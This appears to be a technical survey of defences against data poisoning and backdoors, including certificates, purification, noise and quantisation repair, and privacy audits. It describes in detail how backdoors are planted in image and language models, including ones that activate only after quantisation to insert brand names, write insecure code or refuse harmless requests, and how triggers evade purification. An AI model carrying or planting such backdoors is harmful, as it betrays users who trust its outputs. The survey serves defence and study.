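| Data | Networks | σ | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, RAB | Correct despite the trigger | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
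| MNIST | 1,000 | 0.5 | 92.7% | 92.6% | 41.2% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 59.9% | 56.7% | 42.9% | 24.5% |
| ImageNette | 200 | 0.2 | 93.0% | 91.6% | 38.6% | 15.9% |

For a faint pattern spread over the whole image, the certified share on ImageNette was only 9.2%.

More noise lowers certified accuracy for small triggers and raises it for larger ones, up to a limit that depends on the number of networks. Even if all 1,000 networks agree, the vote count cannot establish a p₁ above 99.3%. With σ = 0.2, this limits √r × ‖δ‖ to 0.49, so the certificate covers a trigger of length 0.1 in at most 24 training images. With 200 networks, the maximum is 13. This limit explains why certified accuracy in the experiments fell abruptly to zero beyond a certain radius.

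Training 1,000 networks was feasible because each started out pretrained and was then trained on only 0.1% of the training data (60 images for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10). For nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by its most similar training examples, Weber and colleagues calculate the vote exactly without retraining. This worked well for detecting spam from e-mail features, with 98.4% clean accuracy and 36.4% certified accuracy against a trigger in one feature, but certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 images was below 2%.

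The certificate does not cover the harm done by the attacker's false labels, because it compares the poisoned training set with one that lacks the trigger but keeps those labels. It also covers only very faint triggers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a trigger of length 0.1 can change one pixel by a tenth of its range, while the 4 × 4 colour patch that Razmi and colleagues used could have a length of up to 6.9.

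### Adding noise to labels as well

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, extended the guarantee to altered labels by adding noise to the training images, their labels and the test image. They used only the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST, reduced every pixel to black or white, and trained 10,000 small networks on 100 images. The noise flipped each pixel and label with a probability of 10%.

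The method certified 36% of the test images against an attacker who can change any two values among all the pixels and labels. This does not cover even a minimal backdoor attack with a one-pixel trigger and one mislabelled training image, which needs three changes: a pixel and the label in training, and a pixel in the test image. Wang and colleagues conclude that the approach is feasible in theory but that existing smoothing methods have limited effectiveness against backdoors.

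The noise level explains much of this. Certifying two changes requires a winning probability of 99.4%. Certifying three requires 99.931%, slightly more than even a unanimous vote of 10,000 networks can establish at the 99.9% confidence level used. A lower probability of leaving each value unchanged would hide more changes but also destroy more of the digits.

### A certificate from differential privacy

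Differentially private training is already random, so its ε can support a certificate without any noise on the data. The proof in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* concerns the average prediction over many training runs on the same data. Let p₁ and p₂ be the average probabilities of the top class and the runner-up. Under pure ε-privacy (with δ = 0), changing k examples cannot reduce p₁ below e^(−kε) × p₁ or raise p₂ above e^(kε) × p₂. The prediction stays the same as long as

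p₁ > e^(2kε) × p₂

or equivalently k < ln(p₁/p₂) / 2ε.

For p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the logarithm of p₁/p₂ is 2.2. At ε = 0.1, k must be below 10.99, so the certificate covers ten poisoned examples. At ε = 2, k must be below 0.55, so it covers none. Covering one example at ε = 2 would require p₁ to be 55 times p₂. The formula somewhat underestimates the number of examples covered when only two classes have any probability, because the runner-up must then exceed 50% to win. Accounting for this raises the number to 16 at ε = 0.1, but it remains zero at ε = 2.

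DP-SGD also has a δ, which makes the condition slightly stricter. For one example it is

p₁ > e^(2ε) × p₂ + (1 + e^ε) × δ

Lowering ε increases certified accuracy only up to a point, because the extra noise makes the model less accurate and brings p₁ and p₂ closer together. In experiments on images and tweets, moderately strong privacy gave better certificates than very strong privacy.

This certificate applies to the average of many private models, so a developer who trains a single model with DP-SGD cannot use it to certify that model's predictions. By contrast, *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* limits how far k poisoned examples can reduce the attacker's expected penalty for failure in a single random training run.

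For a given penalty on clean data, this limit always improves as ε falls. If δ is above zero, the guarantee is weaker, because it no longer rules out a finite number of examples reducing the penalty to zero.

### Certificates from partitioned training

Partitioned training certifies a prediction by counting votes. Like PATE, it relies on each training example affecting only the model trained on it. Deep Partition Aggregation assigns each example to one of N parts by a fixed rule, such as the remainder when the sum of its pixel values is divided by N. It then trains one network on each part, with all random choices fixed in advance, and takes the majority vote.

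Adding or removing an example can change at most one vote, which reduces the winner's lead by at most two. A lead of 21 votes therefore withstands ten such changes, whatever the images and labels are. Replacing an example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition. The method adds no noise, and its certificates have no error rate.

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, report these results for the basic method:

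| Data | Parts | Clean accuracy | Certified against fewer changes | Certified against more changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.8% | 92.1% (100 changes) | 61.8% (400 changes) |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 46.4% (10 changes) | 19.4% (20 changes) |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.8% | 34.0% (20 changes) | 13.6% (50 changes) |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 88.8% | 74.2% (10 changes) | 14.3% (24 changes) |

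Splitting the training data into more parts allows certificates against larger attacks but leaves each network with less data. With 250 parts, each network trained on about 200 CIFAR-10 images and was right only 35% of the time on its own. Voting raised this to 56%, which is still low for CIFAR-10. The method works much better on MNIST, where 50 images are enough to train a network that is right 77% of the time.

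Finite Aggregation, an improved version of the basic method, divides the data into smaller parts and uses each part to train several networks, without changing the average amount of data per network. A poisoned example still reaches the same share of the networks. But some of those networks may already vote against the winner, so the example may reduce the winner's lead by less than the worst case assumed in the basic method. On MNIST, using each part to train 32 networks raised certified accuracy against 400 changes to the training data from 61.8% to 64.3%, but required 38,400 networks instead of 1,200.

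### One certificate for training and test inputs

A backdoor attack alters both the training data and the test input. Partitioning and DP-SGD certify only against the changes to the training data. They show that the poisoned examples did not change the prediction for the triggered image, but a model trained on clean data could still misclassify that image because of the trigger. *Provable Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2026) combines either method with Gaussian noise on the test input and calculates one certificate that covers changes to both the training data and the test input.

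They describe each source of randomness by its privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε instead of a single pair. From the definition of differential privacy, the top class keeps a probability of at least

e^(−ε) × (p₁ − δ(ε))

for every ε, and the program chooses the ε that makes this limit highest. It calculates an upper limit for the runner-up in the same way. The certificate holds if the top class's lower limit exceeds the runner-up's upper limit.

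To combine DP-SGD with input noise, the program calculates the ratio of each random outcome's probability with the attack to its probability without it. The logarithms of these ratios add up across training steps and input noise, so the program can calculate the distribution of their sum numerically. An attacker can divide R changes between adding and removing examples in R + 1 ways, and the program checks each one separately.

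In the CIFAR-10 experiments, DP-SGD used σ = 3 and batches of 128 from 50,000 images. Over eight passes through the data, R poisoned examples shift the result by about R/21 standard deviations of the noise. This is the ratio k × q × √T / σ, which also describes how poisoned examples add up in DP-SGD. If the attacker also changes the test image by a length d, and the input noise has standard deviation s, the two shifts combine approximately as the sides of a right-angled triangle:

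√[(R/21)² + (d/s)²] < ½ × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 1.28.

For partitioned training, the calculation treats the vote as the random choice of one part. With N parts, the choice falls on a poisoned part with probability at most R/N, and the proof then assumes that the attacker controls the output. Otherwise only the input noise matters, so the combined profile is

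δ(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N) × δ_input(ε)

The two formulas give the following numbers of poisoned examples for an image with p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1:

| Change to the test image | DP-SGD, eight passes | Partitioned training, 100 parts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 39 |
| Half a standard deviation of the input noise | 24 | 30 |
| One standard deviation | 16 | 13 |

Partitioning provably protects a prediction against more poisoned examples than DP-SGD when the test image changes little, and DP-SGD protects against more when it changes a lot. In practice p₁ will differ between the two methods, because each partitioned network is trained on only 500 images and DP-SGD adds noise to every update.

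This DP-SGD run has an ε of about 0.15 at δ = 0.00001, for which the simple formula for differential privacy covers about seven poisoned examples instead of 26. Saxena and colleagues report higher certified accuracy for DP-SGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than with an earlier analysis. They also found that the earlier analysis wrongly assumed that several poisoned examples could shift the sum of gradients no further than one can. Further training weakens the certificate because the shift grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 15 passes instead of eight, the certificate would cover about 19 examples.

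The input noise again limits the certificate to faint triggers. One of the MNIST experiments used input noise of 0.2 and allowed the test image to change by a length of 0.2, equivalent to altering one pixel by a fifth of its range. Estimating p₁ and p₂ for DP-SGD also takes a lot of computation, because it requires many separately trained models. The experiments started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so the certificates hold only if that network was clean.

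### How far this is from large models

These methods certify classifiers that choose among a few labels, mostly for small images. The closest equivalent for a language model would be to certify every next-token prediction in an answer.

The privacy-based certificate is impractical for a model like VaultGemma. An attacker with 250 poisoned sequences could cause a shift of up to 5.3 standard deviations. For a token to be certified against that shift, the model would have to predict it in all but about one in 15 million training runs, and confirming this would take about a hundred million runs. Even these figures are optimistic, because the Gaussian approximation understates the attacker's influence when σ is as small as VaultGemma's.

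Partitioning the training data looks less hopeless. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments could change at most 250 votes, so 501 models would be enough if they all agreed. If a developer divided VaultGemma's 13 trillion tokens among them, each would receive about 26 billion, a reasonable amount for a model with a billion weights. Training each model once on its part would take no more computing in total than training a single model of that size once on all the text. But all 501 models would have to run for every token of an answer, and each would have seen only 0.2% of the text, so they would often disagree about rare facts. An attacker who can insert 250 documents may also be able to insert 1,000, which would require at least 2,001 models.

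Certifying the prompt is a separate problem. Gaussian noise suits pixels, but words have no natural measure of distance by which a trigger would count as faint. Randomly replacing tokens would be closer to the method that Wang, Cao and colleagues used for pixels and labels. It could support a certificate for a few changed tokens, but it would also damage the meaning of ordinary prompts.

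## Adding noise to a finished model to disable backdoors

Someone who receives a finished model can still add noise to its inputs or weights, even though they cannot repeat its training with clipped and noisy gradients. Randomised smoothing adds noise to inputs, but its proofs cover only very faint triggers. Other methods target more conspicuous triggers without such proofs.

### Checking whether a prediction survives disturbance

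A trigger has to override whatever else an image contains. A method called STRIP turns this strength into a weakness by checking whether a prediction survives changes that would normally alter it. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, describe the procedure:

1. Make a number of copies of the input, for example 20.
2. Apply a different strong disturbance to each copy.
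3. Run the model on all the copies.
4. Measure how much the predictions vary, using entropy, a measure of randomness. Flag the input if the entropy is low.

If the program calculates entropy from the share of copies that receive each label, the entropy is 0 when all 20 labels agree and 3.3 bits when the labels are spread evenly over ten classes.

Ma and colleagues ran STRIP on an image network with a white square as its trigger. Images with the square had much lower entropy than clean ones, so STRIP could tell them apart. The check requires about 20 extra predictions per input, and it only detects the trigger, without providing the right label for a flagged image.

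STRIP fails against source-specific triggers, which work only on images of certain classes. A strong disturbance presumably hides the class of such an image, so the backdoor doesn't activate and the predictions vary as they would for a clean image. STRIP missed one such backdoor that had an attack success rate of 97.5% and left clean accuracy at 93%.

### Destroying the trigger and restoring the image

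Purification adds enough noise to an image to destroy any trigger, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, to try to recover the right label. Because the diffusion model was trained on ordinary pictures, it should restore the ordinary content but not the trigger. Purification usually adds only a small part of the noise used in diffusion training, since more noise would cause the diffusion model to generate a different picture.

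The amount of noise needed depends on how much the trigger changes the image. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. A trigger with an L2 norm of 0.1 is half a standard deviation, which the noise hides well. A 4 × 4 pixel colour patch can have a norm of 6.9, or about 35 standard deviations, and noise strong enough to hide it would also erase the rest of the picture.

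SampDetox therefore works in two stages:

1. Add weak noise to the whole image and restore it with a diffusion model. This removes faint triggers.
2. Use structural similarity, a measure that compares two images patch by patch, to find areas that may hold a conspicuous trigger. Add strong noise to those areas only, and restore the image again.

*SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) compared SampDetox with three other methods that use diffusion models. DataElixir first tries to detect triggered images and purifies only those. ZIP applies a simple transformation to the image, such as blurring, before the diffusion model restores it. SemPurify, the paper's own method, also blurs the image, but guides the restoration with a description of the image's content from a separate tagging model.

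Each pair in the table gives the attack success rate, then clean accuracy, both averaged over five attacks. Yu and colleagues measured the times on 256 × 256 pixel images with a powerful graphics processor.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | ImageNette | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.9% / 89.4% | 99.8% / 98.1% | 89.9% / 86.2% | – |
| SampDetox | 0.9% / 78.1% | 5.3% / 51.9% | 29.4% / 85.7% | 12.2 |
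| DataElixir | 1.3% / 88.6% | 13.6% / 94.8% | 34.4% / 86.3% | 15.3 |
| ZIP | 2.7% / 75.7% | 6.8% / 81.3% | 6.6% / 81.3% | 1.0 |
| SemPurify | 1.2% / 86.3% | 2.4% / 90.8% | 3.2% / 83.7% | 0.5 |

SampDetox had the lowest attack success rate on CIFAR-10 but lowered clean accuracy by 11 points. On traffic signs, it destroyed most triggers but also much of the image content, and the classifier then misclassified nearly half of the clean signs. It took 12 seconds per image on one processor, so a service that receives one image a second would need a dozen of them.

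SampDetox did better with other kinds of model. Yu and colleagues planted a backdoor in CLIP, a model that links images with text, and tested SampDetox on it. On a collection of everyday objects, the attack success rate fell from 98.3% to 0.3%, while clean accuracy fell only from 92.0% to 90.6%. On pictures of pets, the attack success rate fell from 99.3% to 4.1% and clean accuracy from 96.0% to 89.3%.

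### Triggers that survive purification

SampDetox averaged 29.4% on ImageNette, but its results varied widely by trigger. It reduced the figure to 1.0% for a plain patch, but left it at 31.1% for a patch that the attacker had trained to withstand shifts and changes of scale, and at 97.7% for a faint random pattern blended into the whole picture. DataElixir also failed on the blended pattern, with 96.7%.

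Both methods had removed this kind of pattern from CIFAR-10 images, leaving an attack success rate of at most 1%. Image size may explain part of the difference. The ImageNette images in this test had 64 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images, so a pattern of the same strength per pixel has eight times the Euclidean length, but the noise per pixel does not increase to match. Size cannot explain all of the difference, because SampDetox reduced the attack success rate to 1.2% when the pattern was a cartoon blended half as strongly into the same ImageNette images.

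*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports weaker results for ZIP. On CIFAR-10, ZIP left an attack success rate of 88.2% for label-consistent attacks, in which the poisoned examples keep their correct labels, and 55.1% for triggers that change in appearance or position. Enlarging the trigger patch from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 pixels also raised the attack success rate after purification from 5.6% to 39.1%.

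For patterns blended into larger photographs, ZIP left 88.1% in one study and 4.6% in the other. The studies used different networks and different shares of poisoned data. Each also introduces a competing method that performs best overall in its tests, so a user should test purification on the actual model before relying on either set of figures.

The diffusion model can also contain a backdoor. Training one can take weeks, so most users download one instead. In *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) built diffusion models that restore ordinary images normally but produce harmful versions of images that contain the attacker's trigger. This reduced accuracy after purification by over 80%. They studied purification against adversarial examples, but purification against backdoors relies on the same restoring step. The diffusion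 model should at least come from a different supplier than the classifier it protects.

This kind of purification suits images because pixels, unlike words, can tolerate a little Gaussian noise. For language models, researchers have mostly added the noise to the weights instead.

### Backdoors that stay dormant until quantisation

Quantisation means storing a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory and time. Many people download a language model at full precision and quantise it themselves so that it fits on their computer. An attacker can exploit this by releasing a model that behaves well at full precision and becomes harmful only after quantisation.

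Ma and colleagues showed that quantisation can activate a dormant backdoor in image networks, using TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running models on phones and small devices. The trigger worked on about 1% of images or fewer before quantisation and on at least 98.8% afterwards. STRIP detected nothing in a full-precision network, because the backdoor was not yet active, but it detected triggered images once the network was quantised. A check of a downloaded model must therefore include the quantised version that will be used.

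Quantisation alone can activate a backdoor in a language model, with no trigger in the prompt. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) made a version of Gemma 2B that mentioned McDonald's in 0.13% of its answers at full precision and in 74.5% after 8-bit quantisation. Their version of StarCoder 3B wrote secure code 82.6% of the time at full precision and 2.8% at 8 bits.

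These attacks exploit rounding. The usual methods divide the weights into blocks and take the largest absolute value in each block as the scale s. They then replace each weight w by

ŵ = s × (the permitted level nearest to w/s)

With 8 bits and a scale of 0.127, for instance, the permitted values are 0.001 apart, so every weight between 0.0535 and 0.0545 becomes 0.054. Many full-precision models therefore round to the same quantised model, and some of them can behave well even if the quantised model does not.

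### Why a little noise before rounding can help

To hide the backdoor, the attacker has to move the full-precision weights away from their harmful values without leaving the intervals that round to those values. Many of the altered weights probably end up near the edge of their interval, where a small random change can push them into the next one. For example, a weight of 0.0544 rounds to 0.055 instead of 0.054 if the noise raises it by slightly more than 0.0001.

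Ma and colleagues added a little Gaussian noise to an attacked network and found that most of the rounded weights moved by at most one level, for example from 54 to 53 or 55. This was enough to break the backdoor, while accuracy on clean images stayed nearly the same.

The user must add the noise before quantising, because rounding to the harmful values activates the backdoor. Anyone who downloads an already quantised file therefore cannot use this defence. It also gives no protection if an attacker has tampered with the quantisation software.

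Egashira and colleagues tested the defence on Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion weights. They had altered it so that it would write insecure code after 8-bit quantisation. In the table, a completion counts as secure code if an automatic checker found none of the targeted vulnerabilities in it. HumanEval measures how many programming tasks the model solves, and TruthfulQA is a multiple-choice test of truthfulness.

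| Noise σ | Secure code, full precision | Secure code, 8-bit | HumanEval, 8-bit | TruthfulQA, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0% | 18.5% | 43.6% | 36.9% |
| 0.0001 | 97.9% | 32.6% | 47.0% | 37.3% |
| 0.001 | 98.4% | 97.5% | 47.8% | 39.7% |
| 0.01 | 99.8% | 98.8% | 13.8% | 17.7% |

Noise of 0.001 closed the gap without reducing either test score. Noise of 0.01 made the code even more secure, but the model could no longer solve most of the tasks, so a user who looked only at the security figure would have chosen the wrong setting.

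The noise restores the behaviour of the attacker's full-precision model, not that of the original Phi-2. The original wrote secure code 78.2% of the time, and the attack had raised this to 98.0%, which would make the model more attractive to download. Egashira and colleagues also warn that noise may have effects that benchmarks miss, and want these studied before developers add the defence to quantisation software.

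### More noise can bring the backdoor back

Increasing the noise does not always make the model safer. When Ma and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to two attacked image networks before quantising them, the attack success rate fell, rose and then fell again.

They attribute the first fall to the changes in rounding. Somewhat stronger noise also cancels the fine-tuning that the attacker used to hide the backdoor. The trigger then works at full precision too, and still works after quantisation. Clean accuracy hardly changes, so it can't be used to detect the problem. Only much stronger noise removes the backdoor again, and it also damages the network's ordinary predictions.

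Yang, Tsai and Yu report similar reversals in *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026). They attacked image networks with the method of Egashira and colleagues and with an older one, Qu-ANTI-zation. The table gives attack success rates after quantisation for ResNet-18 and the smaller MobileNetV2.

| Network and data | Attack | Bits | No noise | σ = 0.0001 | σ = 0.001 | σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
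| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | Egashira | 8 | 97.3% | 18.7% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Egashira | 8 | 97.5% | 7.9% | 6.8% | 43.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Egashira | 4 | 97.5% | 93.5% | 31.4% | 67.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Qu-ANTI-zation | 8 | 98.2% | 98.2% | 65.3% | 25.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Qu-ANTI-zation | 4 | 97.5% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | Qu-ANTI-zation | 8 | 99.7% | 98.8% | 4.9% | 96.3% |

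For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8 bits, the best of the three noise levels was 0.001 against one attack and 0.01 against the other. None of the three levels worked against Qu-ANTI-zation at 4 bits. On Tiny ImageNet, raising the noise from 0.001 to 0.01 restored the backdoor and reduced clean accuracy from 59.2% to 3.3%.

The number of bits determines the distance between permitted values. With a scale of 0.127 and evenly spaced levels, this distance is 0.001 at 8 bits and about 0.018 at 4 bits. Noise of 0.001 would change the rounded value of about 63% of weights at 8 bits but only 4% at 4 bits, if the weights lie evenly within their intervals.

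The distance also depends on the largest weight in each block, which differs between models. Egashira and colleagues found that the rounding intervals in Phi-2 were almost twice as wide as in StarCoder 1B. Setting σ in proportion to the distance between levels would therefore make more sense than copying 0.001 from another model. The right σ would still depend on the attack, since the same network at the same number of bits needed different amounts of noise for different attacks.

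### A correction in a chosen direction

Yang and colleagues propose QVec, which replaces the random change with a calculated one. The program quantises the model once and calculates the shift δ = Q(W) − W, where W stands for the full-precision weights and Q(W) for the rounded ones. It then moves the weights the opposite way and quantises the result:

W′ = W − αδ

With α = 0.3, a weight of 0.0544 moves to 0.05452 and rounds to 0.055 instead of 0.054. A weight of 0.0542 moves to 0.05426 and still rounds to 0.054. If the scale stays the same, the method changes the rounding of exactly those weights that lie more than 0.385 of a level from their rounded value. These weights are near the boundaries between rounded values, where the attacker's changes are likely to be largest.

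Gaussian noise is a less precise way to adjust the same weights. With σ = 0.001, it moves a weight of 0.0544 into a higher interval 46% of the time and into a lower one 18% of the time, and leaves it in the same interval the other 36%. The noise also changes weights in the middle of their intervals. Yang and colleagues confirmed that direction matters by shuffling the values of δ within each layer of a model. The shuffled correction worked best at α = 0.8 and was less effective than the original at 0.2 to 0.4.

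One experiment compared noise and QVec on StarCoder 1B, a language model for code, using a separate attacked model for each format. FP4 and NF4 are 4-bit formats. The figures show the share of code that was secure.

| Format | Full precision | Quantised | Quantised after noise of 0.001 | Quantised after QVec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 49.0% | 2.7% | 48.4% | 77.0% |
| FP4 | 76.8% | 3.4% | 66.9% | 90.0% |
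| NF4 | 79.7% | 4.7% | 63.9% | 88.8% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that noise is insufficient here. That conclusion is too harsh at 8 bits, where noise brought the model within a point of its full-precision version, which was secure only 49.0% of the time. The gaps of 10 and 16 points at 4 bits support their conclusion better. But they tried only σ = 0.001 on language models, and the wider intervals at 4 bits may have needed more noise. QVec probably exceeds the full-precision figures because it moves the weights further from the harmful model than the attacker did.

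Noise did better on Gemma 2B, where it reduced the share of answers with an inserted brand name from 92.9% to 2.7% at 8 bits, and from over 80% to 0.07% in both 4-bit formats. In a test of models that refuse harmless requests after quantisation to FP4, noise reduced refusals from 60.7% to 3.7%, and QVec reduced them to 10.3%.

QVec also has a setting, α, which its published procedure selects partly by the attack success rate. Users cannot measure that rate if they do not know what the attacker wanted. The same difficulty applies to σ.

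### Repair without noise

Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, propose a repair method that avoids this choice. ReQOR compares the full-precision and quantised versions of a model layer by layer:

1. Run the quantised model on 50 ordinary prompts.
2. At each layer, give the quantised and full-precision versions the same input, and record the difference between their outputs.
3. Find the directions in which these differences are largest.
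4. Add a small correction to the quantised layer that restores the full-precision output along those directions.

For an input z, the repaired layer returns

f(z) = f_Q(z) + [f_F(z) − f_Q(z)] × P

Here f_Q is the quantised layer, f_F is the full-precision layer, and P keeps only the chosen directions. The program calculates the correction once, without training, and can then discard the full-precision model. Correcting every observed direction raised the average model size from 2.8 to 4.9 gigabytes, but keeping only 32 directions per layer added about 3%.

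Seo and colleagues tested the defences on four language models with three attacks. Each attack was aimed at three harmful behaviours: inserting a brand name, refusing harmless requests and complying with dangerous ones. The first figure in each pair is the highest of the nine attack success rates, each averaged over three quantisation formats. The second is the change in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in percentage points from the undefended quantised model.

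| Model | No defence | Noise, σ = 0.0001 | Noise, σ = 0.001 | QVec, α = 0.3 | ReQOR, all directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88.2% | 33.1% / +1.1 | 3.6% / −0.5 | 4.2% / −5.6 | 3.8% / +3.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 43.3% / +1.7 | 5.6% / −2.7 | 6.2% / −11.4 | 1.6% / +0.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.1% | 6.7% / +2.7 | 1.3% / +0.7 | 1.8% / −4.9 | 1.1% / +3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 89.6% | 47.6% / +0.5 | 10.9% / −0.4 | 2.9% / −5.9 | 11.3% / +1.6 |

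Noise of 0.001 stopped these attacks about as well as ReQOR and lowered MMLU scores by at most 2.7 points. ReQOR raised the score on every model because it also repairs some of the ordinary damage from quantisation. QVec lowered scores more than noise of 0.001 did, although fixing α at 0.3 for every model may have disadvantaged it. Noise of 0.01 severely damaged the models, so the useful range was narrow.

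Noise failed to stop a different type of attack, outlier injection, in which a few extremely large weights stretch the scale so far that other weights round to zero. The attack succeeded 68.2% of the time without a defence, 58.7% with noise of 0.001 and 65.6% with QVec. ReQOR reduced the success rate to 0.3%, or to 6.9% with only 32 directions.

The rounding formula may explain why noise had so little effect. If the largest weight in a block is 10, the permitted values at 8 bits lie 0.079 apart, and every weight smaller than about 0.039 becomes zero. Noise of 0.001 will rarely change which weights become zero, and noise strong enough to do so would ruin the model. Yang and colleagues had tested QVec against a different attack that uses large weights, and it reduced the attack's success on Gemma 2B from 89.7% to 0.3%, so success against one such attack is weak evidence that a defence will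 work against another.

ReQOR restores the behaviour of the full-precision model, so it needs that model to behave well. Seo and colleagues did not test attacks designed to leave little trace in the layer outputs for ordinary prompts, which could hide the directions that need repair.

### Ordinary backdoors in language models

Egashira, Yang, Seo and their colleagues all added noise to language models whose harmful behaviour depended on quantisation. These experiments do not show that weight noise removes an ordinary backdoor from a language model, meaning one that a trigger in the prompt activates at full precision. Yang and colleagues state that QVec does not guarantee protection against ordinary backdoors.

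An ordinary backdoor is probably harder to remove than a dormant one. A dormant backdoor depends on weights staying within narrow rounding intervals, so tiny changes can break it. An ordinary backdoor doesn't depend on those intervals, and noise that damages it may damage useful knowledge just as much.

The rebound that Ma and colleagues observed in image networks supports the same conclusion. The noise undid the fine-tuning that had hidden the backdoor, but the backdoor still worked and clean accuracy was nearly normal. Good benchmark scores after adding noise to a suspect language model are therefore no evidence that an ordinary backdoor is gone. Users who have some clean data can fine-tune the model instead. For example, *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes image classifiers with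 a calculated perturbation in place of random noise.

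## Testing whether the noise works

A model can pass every ordinary benchmark and still reproduce private text or respond to a backdoor trigger. To find out whether noise has helped, a developer has to attack the model with and without the noise and compare the results. A weak attack can miss memorised text or a backdoor that a stronger attack would find.

### A procedure for judging a noise defence

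1. State the threat and the unit of protection: who attacks, what they can see or alter, and whether the defence should protect one record, one person, or a document with all its copies.
2. Run the attack on the same model without the defence.
3. Sweep the noise level from zero to the point where the model stops being useful. For DP-SGD, include a run with clipping alone.
4. Report protection and accuracy together, for the same models, at every noise level.
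5. Repeat each setting with several random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting weights, the order of the data and the noise.
6. Attack again as someone who knows the defence and its settings and can send many queries.

The second step shows whether the attack can detect anything. In tests by Noor and colleagues, Gemma 3 1B leaked almost none of the details that occurred ten times, even without noise. A test of noise on that model at that frequency would have shown nearly perfect protection, but the noise would not have been the cause.

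Testing at a single noise level can mislead, because adding more noise to a finished model's weights sometimes brings a backdoor back. Comparing the results with a run that uses clipping but no noise shows whether the noise adds any protection or only reduces accuracy.

Developers should report the attack success rate for every training run, because an average over seeds can hide the worst case. If a backdoor works every time in one run out of five and always fails in the others, the average is 20%, even though one of the five models is completely compromised. The number of test inputs also matters, because no successes in 100 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of 3%.

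Repeated queries matter most for defences that add fresh noise each time someone uses the model, because a user can keep trying until one attempt succeeds.

### Turning error rates into a lower bound on ε

The ε that a privacy accountant calculates for DP-SGD is an upper bound on leakage. A privacy audit provides a lower bound, by carrying out an attack that would be impossible if ε were any smaller. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, used this procedure:

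1. Choose an example to plant in the training data, and a test that examines a finished model and decides whether the example was there.
2. Train many models with the planted example and equally many without it.
3. Count the positive results in each group.
4. Allow for chance by replacing the first rate with a lower confidence limit, p₁, and the second with an upper one, p₀.
5. Calculate the bound.

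If δ is zero, planting k copies of an example can raise the probability of a positive result by a factor of at most e^(kε). Therefore

ε ≥ ln(p₁/p₀) / k

Suppose we train 500 models with one planted example and 500 without it, and the test is positive for 300 of the first group and 100 of the second. The observed rates are 60% and 20%, and the logarithm of their ratio is 1.10. At 99% confidence, the lower limit on the first rate is 54.2% and the upper limit on the second is 25.0%, so the lower bound on the logarithm is ln(0.542/0.250) = 0.77.

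If the accountant gave ε = 4, the true value is between 0.77 and 4. If it gave 0.5, the audit has almost certainly found a mistake, such as a program that forms its batches differently than the accountant assumes. The audit and the accountant must also define a single change the same way, as either a replacement or an addition.

The number of training runs limits the lower bound on ε that an audit can establish. With 500 models in each group and a test that makes no errors, the confidence limits are 98.9% for the true positive rate and 1.1% for the false positive rate, which gives a lower bound of 4.54. With this method, establishing a lower bound of 8 would take about 16,000 models in each group.

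A stronger conversion is possible if the leakage follows the pattern of Gaussian noise. *SnapAudit* (2025), which audits private prompting of language models, first calculates

μ = Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₀)

where μ is the shift that the planted example causes, measured in standard deviations of the noise. It then converts μ into the matching ε for a chosen δ. In the example, μ is 0.78, which corresponds to ε ≈ 3.3 at δ = 0.00001. The same counts thus give a bound of 0.77 or 3.3, depending on whether the auditor assumes a Gaussian pattern. Anyone comparing two audits should check which conversion each one used.

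### How a weak attack makes a model look private

Jagielski and colleagues first tried an ordinary backdoor as the planted example. They used pictures of T-shirts and trousers from Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of small clothing images, with a white square in the corner as the trigger. With clipping and no noise, the audit gave a bound on ε of at most 0.11. Training without noise has no finite ε, so the weak attack made an unprotected model look extremely private.

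The ordinary backdoor relies on long gradients, which clipping shortens. Jagielski and colleagues therefore designed planted examples that push the model in a direction where ordinary data vary little, so that even a clipped gradient stands out. On the same unprotected model, the new attack reached 4.54, the highest value possible with 500 runs per group.

Even the stronger attack depended heavily on the starting weights. The table gives its bounds for a small network with a clipping norm of 1.

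| Theoretical ε | Same starting weights in every run | Usual random starting weights | Twice the usual spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
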